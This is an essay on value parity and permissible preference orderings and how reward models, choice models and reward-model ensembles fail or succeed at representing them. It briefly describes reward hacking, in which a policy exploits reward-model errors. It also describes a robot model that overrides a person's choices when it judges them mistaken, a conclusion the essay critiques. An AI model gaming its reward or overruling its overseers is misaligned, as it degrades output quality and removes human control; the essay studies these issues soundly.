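# Learning sets of permissible preference orderings from human choices and comparisons

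## Parity, permissible orderings and learning from comparisons

In the philosophy of value, two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual examples pair very different things, such as a career in law and a career in philosophy, or Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. One account explains parity through preferences. On this account, several rankings of the same options can be permissible, meaning that a person could adopt any of them without making an evaluative mistake. Two options are on a par when the first is higher in some permissible rankings and the second is higher in others.

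Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. AI developers use it to train language models. In the common form of the method, people choose between two options at a time, and a program then scores every option so that those people tend to pick score higher. These scores give a single ranking. But if the permissible-orderings account is right, the program needs to learn a set of rankings, and it is not obvious that choices carry enough information to recover that set.

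### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have mostly assumed that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and argues against it. She relies mainly on a test that earlier philosophers had also used. The test starts with two options, A and B, neither of which is better than the other, and adds a third, A+, which is slightly but definitely better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good.

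In Chang's example, A is a particular career as a corporate lawyer and B a particular career as a philosopher, with the details chosen so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves A but does not seem to make it better than B. She runs the same test on a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, partly to answer the suggestion that one option is better and we just don't know which. That suggestion is harder to defend here because people have a special authority over what tastes better to them.

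The improvement must be large enough to make the original option noticeably better, but small enough not to change how it compares with the alternative. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, compares lemon sorbet with apple pie and adds a dollop of whipped cream to the pie. If one dollop is too little for the eater to notice, Chang suggests two dollops and some cinnamon. All the comparisons must also concern the same thing, here how good the desserts taste to the eater right now. Otherwise the improvement might count in one comparison and be irrelevant in another.

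Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It assumes that when two careers are very different, one extra dollar can never turn the worse one into the better one. The legal career is worse than the philosophical one at a low enough salary and better at a high enough salary, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and a single dollar would have made the difference. This argument closely resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to destroy a heap. Chang acknowledges the likeness and argues separately that the argument does not depend on vagueness.

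The small-improvement test rules out "better", "worse" and "equally good", but it does not show that the options are comparable. Chang needs a second argument for that. She imagines a series that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor, where each sculptor is slightly less creative than the last in one respect. Mozart is plainly comparable with the bad sculptor because he is far more creative. If one small change in one respect cannot destroy comparability, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. This argument is weaker than the first because the boundary of comparability may be vague. If it is, Mozart could be clearly comparable with the bad sculptor and clearly not comparable with Michelangelo, with no sharp break in between. *Parity and Comparability* also objects to this argument. A person who passes the small-improvement test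 has therefore given good evidence against equality, but rather less evidence for parity over incomparability.

### A set of permissible orderings

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, supplies the formal account. He starts from an old idea: to call one thing better than another is to say that one ought to prefer it. The philosopher Joshua Gert had pointed out that "ought" has a weaker partner, "may", and that parity could be a matter of what one may prefer. Rabinowicz collects all the permissible preference orderings of a set of options into a class, K, and defines the value relations from it:

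- x is better than y if every ordering in K ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every ordering in K ranks them level.
- x and y are on a par if some ordering in K ranks x above y and some other ordering in K ranks y above x.

In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) traces parity to comparisons along several dimensions that can be weighted in different but equally justified ways, so more than one ordering can be permissible. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) also let each admissible set of weights produce one permissible ordering, and they treat agreement about a pair as a matter of degree, measured by the share of orderings that agree.

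Suppose two options are scored on two dimensions, with A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8). They might be two jobs, the first better paid and the second more interesting. A person who puts weight w on the first dimension and 1 − w on the second values A at 8w + 4(1 − w) and B at 4w + 8(1 − w). Suppose also that any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. The value of A minus the value of B is 8w − 4, which is negative at w = 0.4 and positive at w = 0.6. Below, A's score on the first dimension rises by various amounts while B stays fixed.

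| Option compared with B = (4, 8) | Its value minus B's | Range for w from 0.4 to 0.6 | Relation to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 4) | 8w − 4 | −0.8 to 0.8 | on a par |
| A+ = (8.5, 4) | 8.5w − 4 | −0.6 to 1.1 | on a par |
| (10, 4) | 10w − 4 | 0 to 2 | borderline |
| (11, 4) | 11w − 4 | 0.4 to 2.6 | better |

A+ beats A at every permissible weight, since it has more of one thing and no less of the other. But A+ and B are still on a par, because B ranks higher at permissible weights below about 0.47. The improvement to 11 is large enough to put the improved option ahead of B at every permissible weight. So parity survives improvements up to a certain size, and the width of the permissible range determines that size. If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, A and B would be equally good, and the step to 8.5 would be enough to make A+ better than B.

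In the row for (10, 4), the improved option ties with B at w = 0.4 and ranks higher at every other permissible weight. It is not better than B, because one permissible ordering allows indifference, but it is not equal to B either. This relation has no everyday name, and Rabinowicz would say only that the improved option is at least as good as B. He notes that a similar model of Chang's, built on ranges of utility differences like those in the table, counts such cases as parity. He finds this implausible because no permissible ordering ranks B higher.

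The numbers above show why the orderings can't be replaced by a separate range of permissible values for each option. Gert proposed using such ranges, with x better than y when the lowest permissible value of x exceeds the highest permissible value of y. Depending on the weight, A is worth between 5.6 and 6.4, and A+ between 5.8 and 6.7. These ranges overlap, so Gert's rule does not make A+ better than A, though no permissible weight ranks it lower. A relaxed rule could require only that both ends of one range lie above the corresponding ends of the other. That rule would place A+ above A, but it would also wrongly place A+ above B, which has the same range as A.

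Rabinowicz proves that no choice of ranges can make Gert's rule work. Let B+ = (4, 8.5) be an improved B that is better than B and still on a par with A. Suppose the top of A's range is at least as high as the top of B's. A+ is better than A, so under Gert's rule its whole range lies above the top of A's, and hence above the top of B's. That would make A+ better than B, which it isn't. If B's top is higher, the same reasoning makes B+ better than A, which it isn't either. Separate ranges don't record which values go together. For example, A+ has its low value of 5.8 at w = 0.4, where A is worth only 5.6. A learning method that reports a score with an error bar for each option loses the same information.

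A learner could correctly classify every pair of options as on a par and still not be able to determine K. Rabinowicz gives a case with three options. In the first class the permissible orderings, from best to worst, are xyz, xzy and zyx; in the second they are yxz, yzx and zxy. The two classes have no ordering in common, but in both, every pair is on a par and indifference is never allowed. The weights in the running example reduce this ambiguity by linking the comparisons, but this relies on an assumption about how the orderings arise.

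To define incomparability, Rabinowicz allows an ordering to have gaps, which are pairs of options between which the person neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Two options are incomparable when every permissible ordering has a gap between them, so it would be a mistake to prefer either one or to be indifferent. They are weakly incomparable when at least one permissible ordering has a gap there. In the running example, each weight gives a ranking of every pair of options, so there are no gaps, and A and B are what he calls fully on a par. Clear cases of incomparability are harder to find. His examples include a person compared with a state of affairs, and perhaps Sophie's choice between her children, though he suspects that morality, not rationality, forbids a preference there.

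The gaps affect what an observer can infer from a choice. In the 2008 paper, a preference is a disposition to make a reasoned choice. Someone with a gap can still pick an option if they must, but they haven't resolved the conflict between the reasons on each side, so their pick doesn't express a preference. Someone who is indifferent has found the reasons equally balanced and chooses without difficulty. An observer who sees only that a person chose A can't tell these cases apart.

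According to Rabinowicz, someone who finds the reasons for A stronger can prefer A to B and still judge them to be on a par, because they can see their own weighting as optional. A person with w = 0.6 may choose A over B every time and accept that a colleague with w = 0.4 is making no mistake. If so, even perfectly consistent choices are compatible with parity. The choices reveal the ordering the person holds but not which other orderings they could permissibly have held, and this is a large part of why K is hard to learn.

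This also distinguishes the account from a theory of vagueness. If the orderings in K were ways of making a vague word precise, "A is better than B" would be neither true nor false whenever some orderings placed A above B and others placed B above A. For Rabinowicz, the sentence is false in such cases, and "A and B are on a par" is true.

Rabinowicz later changed his view of what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the transitivity of "better than" rests on a norm of rational choice, but most people think it is true because of what the words mean. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he therefore treats a preference as a difference in how strongly a person favours two things, each considered by itself. The definitions in terms of K do not change. I think this is probably a better theory of value, but it weakens the link between preference and choice that preference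 learning depends on.

### Fitting one score to forced comparisons

A reward model is a program that gives each option a single score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained one on human comparisons. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. The reward model, a neural network, learned to predict the answers, and a second network learned to behave in ways that earned a high predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

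Language-model developers adopted the method, comparing two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard recipe around the release of ChatGPT had three steps, the second of which was training the reward model. Training now has many more stages, some of which reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Developers still use reward models fitted to preferences as well. The published recipe for DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, ends with a stage that combines both kinds of reward.

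Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the most common basis for fitting them. Write r(A) for the score of option A. The chance that a person picks A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50 per cent, 0.8 gives about 69 per cent, and 2.6 gives about 93 per cent. Adding the same number to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

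To fit the model, a developer collects many pairs in which somebody picked a winner and adjusts the scores to make those picks as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is −log P(winner over loser), which is large when the model gave the actual choice a low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Inconsistent answers are modelled as chance variation around one fixed pair of scores. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, however far apart the clips' scores are.

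Giving each option a single score cannot represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose the scores respected the running example, in which A+ is better than A, B+ is better than B, A+ is not better than B, and B+ is not better than A. Then r(A) < r(A+) ≤ r(B) < r(B+) ≤ r(A), so r(A) would have to be less than itself. More data or a bigger network would not help. Rabinowicz notes that an ordering must be complete to be represented by numbers. Each permissible ordering in the example is complete and can be represented by its own scores, but a single assignment of numbers cannot represent the disagreement among them.

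A predicted chance near one half doesn't represent the missing relation either. The formula gives that result whenever two scores are close, and close scores mean the options are nearly equal in value. A small improvement to one option should then lead everyone to favor it, at least slightly.

The reward model has to settle on a single weighting. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as one that approximates the features of a response multiplied by their "true weights". In the running example, that means a single w. At w = 0.5 the two options tie, and at w = 0.52 A is ahead by 0.16. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, either result accurately reflects one permissible ordering but misrepresents how A and B compare in value.

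Some studies don't force raters to choose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions that raters are sometimes offered a tie, and Christiano and colleagues let theirs say that two clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and left the "unable to compare" answers out of the data. A rater who found two clips on a par could thus report an equality that did not hold, pick one, or say they were unable to compare the clips and have the answer dropped.

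Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to discarding refusals to rank, a practice they describe as common. They argue that a refusal can be informative because it shows where a person's objectives conflict. They use "incomparable" broadly, for any pair in which neither option is better on every objective. This includes A and B, but also (11, 4) and B, which the permissible weights do rank. They also recognise that people decline to compare when the question is ambiguous or the information incomplete, and that discarding refusals removes both kinds.

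## What forced comparisons can and cannot tell apart

Suppose a developer has people choose between A = (8, 4) and B = (4, 8) a thousand times, with no ties or refusals allowed, and A wins about 500 times. A reward model fitted to those answers gives A and B nearly the same score. The two may be nearly equal in value, but parity could produce the same split, and so could several other things. Further comparisons rule out some of these explanations.

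### Five explanations of an even split

- Equality: A and B are equally good. People are indifferent but have to pick something, so they pick A about as often as B.
- Noise: there is one underlying ranking, perhaps with A slightly ahead, but the difference is small and people often misjudge it.
- Ignorance: one weighting of the two dimensions is right, but people don't know which. They go by a guess, and the guess changes from one occasion or person to the next.
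- Disagreement: each person has a settled ranking. Half of them put A first and half put B first.
- Parity: it is permissible to prefer either option. People who have not settled on a preference pick arbitrarily because the question requires an answer.

In any real sample, it is hard to tell two equally good options from two that differ slightly when people choose noisily. If A is slightly better and people pick it 51 per cent of the time, a thousand answers won't be enough to detect the difference reliably, because the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, larger than the one-point gap from an even split.

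Apart from ties, uncertainty about the weight w makes one person's answers vary only if their guess at w keeps changing. Someone who always uses 0.5, the average of the possible values, behaves as if A and B were equal. They may pick either of those two, but they always choose A+ = (8.5, 4) over B.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, separates ignorance from parity using the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard if the student could predict exactly what each course would achieve, though some philosophers attribute all such difficulty to ignorance. Wang also thinks that picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but seems unfitting in the student's case, where people feel pressure to deliberate. A paid rater comparing two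 chatbot answers is presumably closer to the holidaymaker, so preference data could realistically include arbitrary picks.

### Two models that give the same percentages

Suppose a person's weight on the first dimension, w, is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6 for each choice. A beats B when 8w − 4 is positive, which happens when w is above 0.5, or half the time. A+ beats B when 8.5w − 4 is positive, which happens when w is above about 0.471, or 64.7 per cent of the time.

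The varying weights and a Bradley-Terry model with w fixed at 0.5 can give the same two percentages. At that weight, A and B are each worth 6 and A+ is worth 6.25, so the Bradley-Terry model has one ranking, in which A and B tie. Each option's score is its value multiplied by a slope k, which controls how strongly choices respond to a difference in value. Because A and B tie, each wins half the time for any k. For A+ to beat B 64.7 per cent of the time, k has to be ln(0.647/0.353) divided by 0.25, or about 2.42.

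Large enough improvements to A would distinguish these two formulas. With the varying weights, (10, 4) beats B every time, while under the Bradley-Terry model with this slope it wins about 92 per cent of the time. But this difference is evidence only against the logistic curve. A different increasing function of the value difference could match the varying weights for every improvement to A on the first dimension, as long as the comparison is always with B.

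### Comparing A+ with A

A handful of comparisons between A+ and A, leaving out B, is enough to tell the models apart. At weight w, A+ is worth 0.5w more than A. This is positive at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so a person whose weight varies within that range chooses A+ every time. In the Bradley-Terry model, A+ exceeds A by 0.25, the same amount by which it exceeds B, so the predicted chance of choosing A+ is again 64.7 per cent. If that prediction were right, A+ would win ten comparisons in a row only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

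Changing the curve does not help here. If the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on their scores, and rises steadily with the first option's score, then an even split between A and B means that they have the same score, so A+ must do equally well against both.

A developer who fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway gets distorted scores. Suppose the three comparisons appear equally often in the data, A ties with B, A+ beats B 64.7 per cent of the time, and A+ always beats A. The best-fitting scores give A+ an 86 per cent chance of beating A and a 78 per cent chance of beating B. They give A only a 36 per cent chance of beating B, although the two tied. Fitting A's losses to A+ requires lowering A's score or raising A+'s, and lowering A's score also makes A look worse than B.

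### Why similar options are easier to compare

Economists and psychologists noticed this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu criticised R. Duncan Luce's choice model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to menus of any size. Debreu's example used a recording of Debussy's quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. If a listener is equally likely to choose either recording in any pair, Luce's model gives each recording a third of the choices from all three, so adding the second Beethoven recording reduces Debussy's share from a half to a third. One would expect the two Beethoven recordings to compete mostly with each other and leave Debussy's share near a half.

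The problem also appears with only two options at a time. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces it to a 1958 example by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, in which a consumer is equally likely to choose either of two bundles of goods because the trade-offs are hard to evaluate. If a little is added to the first bundle, the consumer will clearly prefer it to the original, but we would not expect the addition to settle the choice between it and the second bundle. This is the small-improvement test expressed in choice frequencies. The statistician L. J. Savage gave a similar example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Offering a second bicycle with a bell doesn't end the hesitation, but if made to choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

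These examples conflict with a condition called strong transitivity. If people choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, the condition requires them to choose x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A+ beats A every time and A beats B half the time, so A+ would have to beat B every time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity holds exactly when the probability of choosing x over y depends only on a score for each option, rising with x's score and falling with y's. A clear violation therefore rules out every such model, including the Bradley-Terry model.

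Tversky and Russo also tested the condition by showing prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asking which had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each half the time when comparing the two. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the one with a different shape.

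This matters for parity because areas can't be on a par. The two rectangles were equal in area, and the third was larger than both. Yet the answers show the pattern of the small-improvement test, in which a slight improvement is easy to see against a similar option and hard to see against a different one. So limits of perception alone can produce the pattern, even when there is one correct ranking.

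Choices about value show the pattern too. In an experiment described by He and Natenzon, 21 Caltech undergraduates chose between simple lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a high-risk and a low-risk lottery for each student until the student chose them about equally often. When another lottery had both a larger prize and a higher probability of winning than the low-risk one, students chose it over the low-risk one 95 per cent of the time, but over the high-risk one only 78 per cent of the time. The high-risk and low-risk lotteries might have been on a par for the students, but the percentages can't establish that, because rectangles give much the same result. Female túngara frogs also violate strong transitivity when they choose between males' calls, and few people would attribute a set of permissible orderings to frogs.

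### Noise that similar options share

The rectangles have one correct ranking, so it must be possible to fit the answers with one ranking plus noise. The Bradley-Terry model fails because it treats the noise in each option as independent. On a given day, a person comparing jobs may overestimate how much they care about pay. This raises the apparent value of both A and A+, so the error mostly cancels out when the person compares those two, but not when they compare A+ with B, the more interesting job.

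The nested logit model, which economists use to study demand, handles this by grouping similar options into nests. Within a nest, it divides the difference in value by a number λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means that the options share more of their noise. If A and A+ are in a nest with λ = 0.1 and B is outside it, the two comparisons with B stay at 50 and 64.7 per cent, but A+ now beats A 99.8 per cent of the time. A model with a single ranking can therefore again match the results of varying weights.

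Nested logit belongs to a larger family that He and Natenzon study, in which

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = F\left(\frac{u(x) - u(y)}{d(x, y)}\right)$$

Here u(x) is the value of option x, d is a distance that measures how different two options are, and F is an increasing function that gives 50 per cent at zero. A greater distance brings the choice frequencies closer to 50 per cent. He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice frequencies fits this formula exactly when it satisfies moderate transitivity. Under this condition, if x beats y 60 per cent of the time and y beats z 80 per cent of the time, x must beat z more than 60 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 80 per cent. The rectangle, lottery and frog data all satisfy moderate transitivity.

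The formula always produces a complete ranking, because whichever option wins more than half the time has the higher u. To fit the choices of Georgescu-Roegen's consumer, it must set u(A+) above u(A) and u(A) equal to u(B), with A+ closer to A than to B. The model therefore reproduces the frequencies of the small-improvement test but still assigns A and B equal value. Parity would appear only as a large distance between A and B, which can also mean that two things are hard to compare by eye, as with the rectangles.

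The varying weights fit the same formula. At weight w, A is worth 4 + 4w, A+ is worth 4 + 4.5w and B is worth 8 − 4w, so A and A+ rise with w while B falls. Here u is an option's value at the average weight of 0.5, and the distance between two options is the difference between their slopes in w, which is 0.5 for A and A+ and 8.5 for A+ and B. Dividing the difference in u by the distance gives 0.5 for A+ against A and about 0.03 for A+ against B. Each result is the gap between 0.5 and the weight at which the two options tie. Because w is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6, it never reaches the weight at which A+ ties with A, so A+ always beats A. A+ beats B 64.7 per cent of the time.

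The same formula therefore describes both a single ranking at w = 0.5 with correlated noise and a weight that varies within the permissible range. If the noise has the right form, no number of forced comparisons can distinguish the two.

### What pooled answers leave open

Suppose now that the weight w varies between people instead of within one person. Each person's w is fixed, and the weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Half the people rank A above B, 64.7 per cent rank A+ above B, and all rank A+ above A. After pooling the answers, the developer cannot tell from these percentages whether one person's weight varied or many people had different weights.

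Arbitrary picking under parity can produce the same figures, depending on how people pick. If they toss a fair coin whenever two options are on a par, they choose A+ over B only half the time, since A+ and B are still on a par. If they adopt one of the permissible orderings at random and follow it, they choose A+ over B 64.7 per cent of the time. The idea of parity doesn't favour either method.

| How the answers arise | A over B | A+ over B | A+ over A |
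|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, with no slips | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One ranking, independent noise (Bradley-Terry) | 50% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| One ranking, shared noise (nested logit, λ = 0.1) | 50% | 64.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignorance, with a new guess at w for each choice | 50% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Disagreement, each person with a fixed w | 50% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Parity, picking by a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |
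| Parity, picking a permissible ordering at random | 50% | 64.7% | 100% |

The comparisons rule out equality without slips and a single ranking with independent noise. Shared noise, ignorance, disagreement and one form of parity all remain possible. These differ by at most a fraction of a percentage point, and a small change in λ would remove that difference.

Economists have long used one set of equations for several of these cases. *Time will tell* (2018) says that the random part of a person's utility can represent misperception, passing changes in taste or differences between people. It also warns that the results may be driven by the distribution assumed for the random part, which nobody can observe directly. The slope of 2.42 and the nest with λ = 0.1 are assumptions of this kind.

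Recording who gave which answer would recover some of the information lost by pooling. If each person has a fixed weight, everyone who picks A over B must also pick A+ over B, while only about 29 per cent of those who pick B over A will do so. If the weight changes at every choice, 64.7 per cent of each group will pick A+ over B. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) gives a general result: the joint distribution of choices across menus can identify the distribution of preferences where separate choice frequencies cannot. But these are the preferences people act on. A person who faces parity, picks one permissible ordering and sticks to it will give the same linked answers as a person who thinks that ordering is the only correct one.

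Forced comparisons can also hide the fact that some people have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split in two-way labels reflects lasting differences, answers other than "A" or "B" that the forced choice conceals, or both. In the running example, if choices split evenly between A and B, anywhere from none to all of the people could be undecided. Even when A+ beats B 64.7 per cent of the time, about 71 per cent of people could be tossing a fair coin, if the other 29 per cent all prefer A+. If the coin can be biased, everyone could be undecided.

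A version of the same difficulty arises in training language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They argue that two-way comparisons can be insufficient when groups of people differ in ways the data do not record, and propose having people rank three or more responses instead.

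Some patterns of forced choice would rule out a single ranking even with shared noise. Suppose people follow each of the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy a third of the time. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two times in three. He and Natenzon point out that their formula can't produce such a cycle. The cycle shows that the choices follow more than one ordering, but it could come from three groups of voters, as in the Condorcet paradox, or from one person picking among three permissible orderings. The running example can never produce a cycle, because the option worth more at w = 0.5 always wins more than half the time.

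Different sets of orderings can also produce the same choice frequencies, much as in Rabinowicz's case with three options. With an even mix of xyz and zyx, each option in any pair is chosen half the time, and the same is true of an even mix of yxz and zxy.

### Treating a forced choice as a mistake

A learner that assumes a single ranking has to count some of these answers as errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what this means for a person with two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, which may rank the options differently. They assume that the person makes no slips. When a forced choice involves a conflict between the two functions, the person combines them as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂ and picks the option with the higher total. The weight w is not fixed. The person draws it afresh for each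 choice from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with mean t and a parameter s that controls how tightly the draws cluster around t. For large s, the chance of choosing x over y is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{v(x) - v(y)}{\sigma(x, y)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x, y) = \tau\,\left|\,[\nu_1(x) - \nu_1(y)] - [\nu_2(x) - \nu_2(y)]\,\right|$$

Here v is the combined utility at the average weight t, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ² = t(1 − t)/s. This has the same form as a standard model of bounded rationality, in which a person has one utility function and judges it with random error. So a fully rational person who is forced to choose between incomparable options looks like someone with a single ranking who makes mistakes.

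The standard model has the same noise for every pair, whereas here σ varies between pairs. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the two dimensions of the running example, with t = 0.5 and s = 75, which gives w about the same spread as the uniform range from 0.4 to 0.6. The noise is then 17 times as large for A+ against B as for A+ against A, and A+ beats B about 69 per cent of the time but beats A almost always. A learner that allowed for pair-dependent noise could detect this variation, but as the rectangles show, noise that grows with the difference between two options is not evidence of two utility functions.

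Benavoli and colleagues mainly study what a robot would do after learning from such answers. In their model, the robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing or let the person decide. Suppose it proposes replacing B with A+ and is certain that the person's utility is the combined one, so that A+ is worth 6.25 and B is worth 6. If the robot lets the person decide, the person will choose B about 31 per cent of the time, and the expected value is about 6.17, compared with 6.25 if the robot acts without asking. In general, a robot that is certain of the person's utility and regards the person as error-prone never gains by letting the person decide.

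That calculation treats choosing B as a loss of 0.25. If A+ and B are on a par, choosing B is not a mistake, and the loss appears only because the robot evaluates every choice at the average weight. Economists sometimes call incomplete preferences a form of bounded rationality. Wang similarly objects that this label suggests a flaw or a lack of information where there may be neither. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and show that a robot then has no reason to overrule a rational person.

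Like Drago and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues count two options as incomparable whenever the two utility functions disagree about them, even (11, 4) and B. The result also requires the weight to change between choices, because someone with a fixed weight gives consistent answers. Benavoli and colleagues consider this reasonable because people can't apply exactly the same weight every time, and cite other mechanisms with a similar effect, but it is still an assumption about how people choose.

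## What disagreement within a reward-model ensemble measures

A reward model has only one ranking, but developers often train several models for the same task and use them together as an ensemble. If some members rank A above B and others rank B above A, the ensemble resembles a set of permissible orderings. This disagreement does not necessarily mean that A and B are on a par, because members can disagree for other reasons, which depend on how the developer built the ensemble.

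### How developers build ensembles

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a head, a small layer that outputs a score, and then fine-tunes the model on comparisons. Pretraining and fine-tuning both depend on a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting values of new parameters and the order of the training examples.

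The simplest ensembles vary only the fine-tuning seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models this way. They gave each one all the data, because training on less makes the individual models worse. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining seed as well. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per task at each size.

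Members can also share most of their parameters. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten heads on one frozen language model, which cut storage from about 90 gigabytes to about 9. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three heads on a shared model performed similarly to three separate models. A developer can also train members on different samples of the data, or weight the objectives differently for each member.

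### How developers combine the scores

Developers mostly use ensembles to prevent reward hacking. A language model trained to earn a high score can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the score rises while the quality of the responses falls. If the members make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores R₁ to Rₖ that the k members give a response:

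- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the training comparisons for much smaller reward models and later graded the responses those models selected. When picking the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final grade by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent when the researchers had deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean score eventually made the responses worse, but the two more cautious rules avoided this.

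Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller gains with human preference data. In one test, reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the language model's ordinary output. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds won 90 per cent of these comparisons, those whose members had different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3 per cent, and single reward models won 85.3 per cent on average. The combining rule usually made little difference.

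All these rules turn the members' scores back into a single ranking. Suppose the three members of an ensemble score the options of the running example with w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table adds a compromise option, C, and uses λ = 0.5.

| Option | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 4) | 5.6, 6, 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.95 |
| A+ = (8.5, 4) | 5.8, 6.25, 6.7 | 6.25 | 5.8 | 6.18 |
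| B = (4, 8) | 6.4, 6, 5.6 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.95 |
| C = (5.9, 5.9) | 5.9, 5.9, 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

All three rules put A+ above B and tie A with B, as if the options were comparable in the ordinary way. C is on a par with each of the others, but the lowest-score rule ranks it first and the mean ranks it last. If the members' scores differ because of mistakes, it makes sense to be wary of an option that one member scores low. If the scores instead reflect permissible weightings, a low score doesn't indicate a mistake, and the lowest-score rule just favours compromises.

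The spread of each option's own scores is no better as a sign of parity because, like Gert's separate ranges, it doesn't record which values go together. The relevant measure is how much the gap between two options varies across members. The standard deviation of that gap is 0.04 for A+ and A but 0.69 for A+ and B, where the gap also changes sign. Finding a set of orderings therefore requires comparing the options within each member separately.

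### Wang's unanimity rule

Wang proposes an ensemble in which each member combines the same objectives into one score but weighs them slightly differently. The system doesn't take a vote or average the scores. If all members rank one option higher, the system prefers it. If all members score the options equally, the system is indifferent. If the members disagree, the system classifies the choice as hard. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury.

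In the running example, two members with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 are enough to apply the rule. They disagree about how to rank A and B. Both rank A+ above A, but they still disagree about A+ and B, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test, which no single reward model can do. Both rank (11, 4) above B, so they agree once A is improved enough.

These verdicts match Rabinowicz's definitions for the whole range of permissible weights, not just the two in the ensemble. The gap between two options' scores changes linearly with w, so if one option is ahead at both ends of the range, it is ahead everywhere in between. The rule leaves open only borderline cases such as (10, 4) and B, where one member scores the options equally and the other scores one higher. A developer could add "at least as good" as a verdict for these cases.

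The proposal resembles robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when some quantities such as the weights are uncertain. Wang points out that robust optimisation assumes there is a correct set of weights that the designer doesn't know, whereas the members of this ensemble are all acceptable and none is the correct one. The small-improvement test can't be used to distinguish these two readings, because the calculation is the same for both. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration and does not test whether it is technically feasible.

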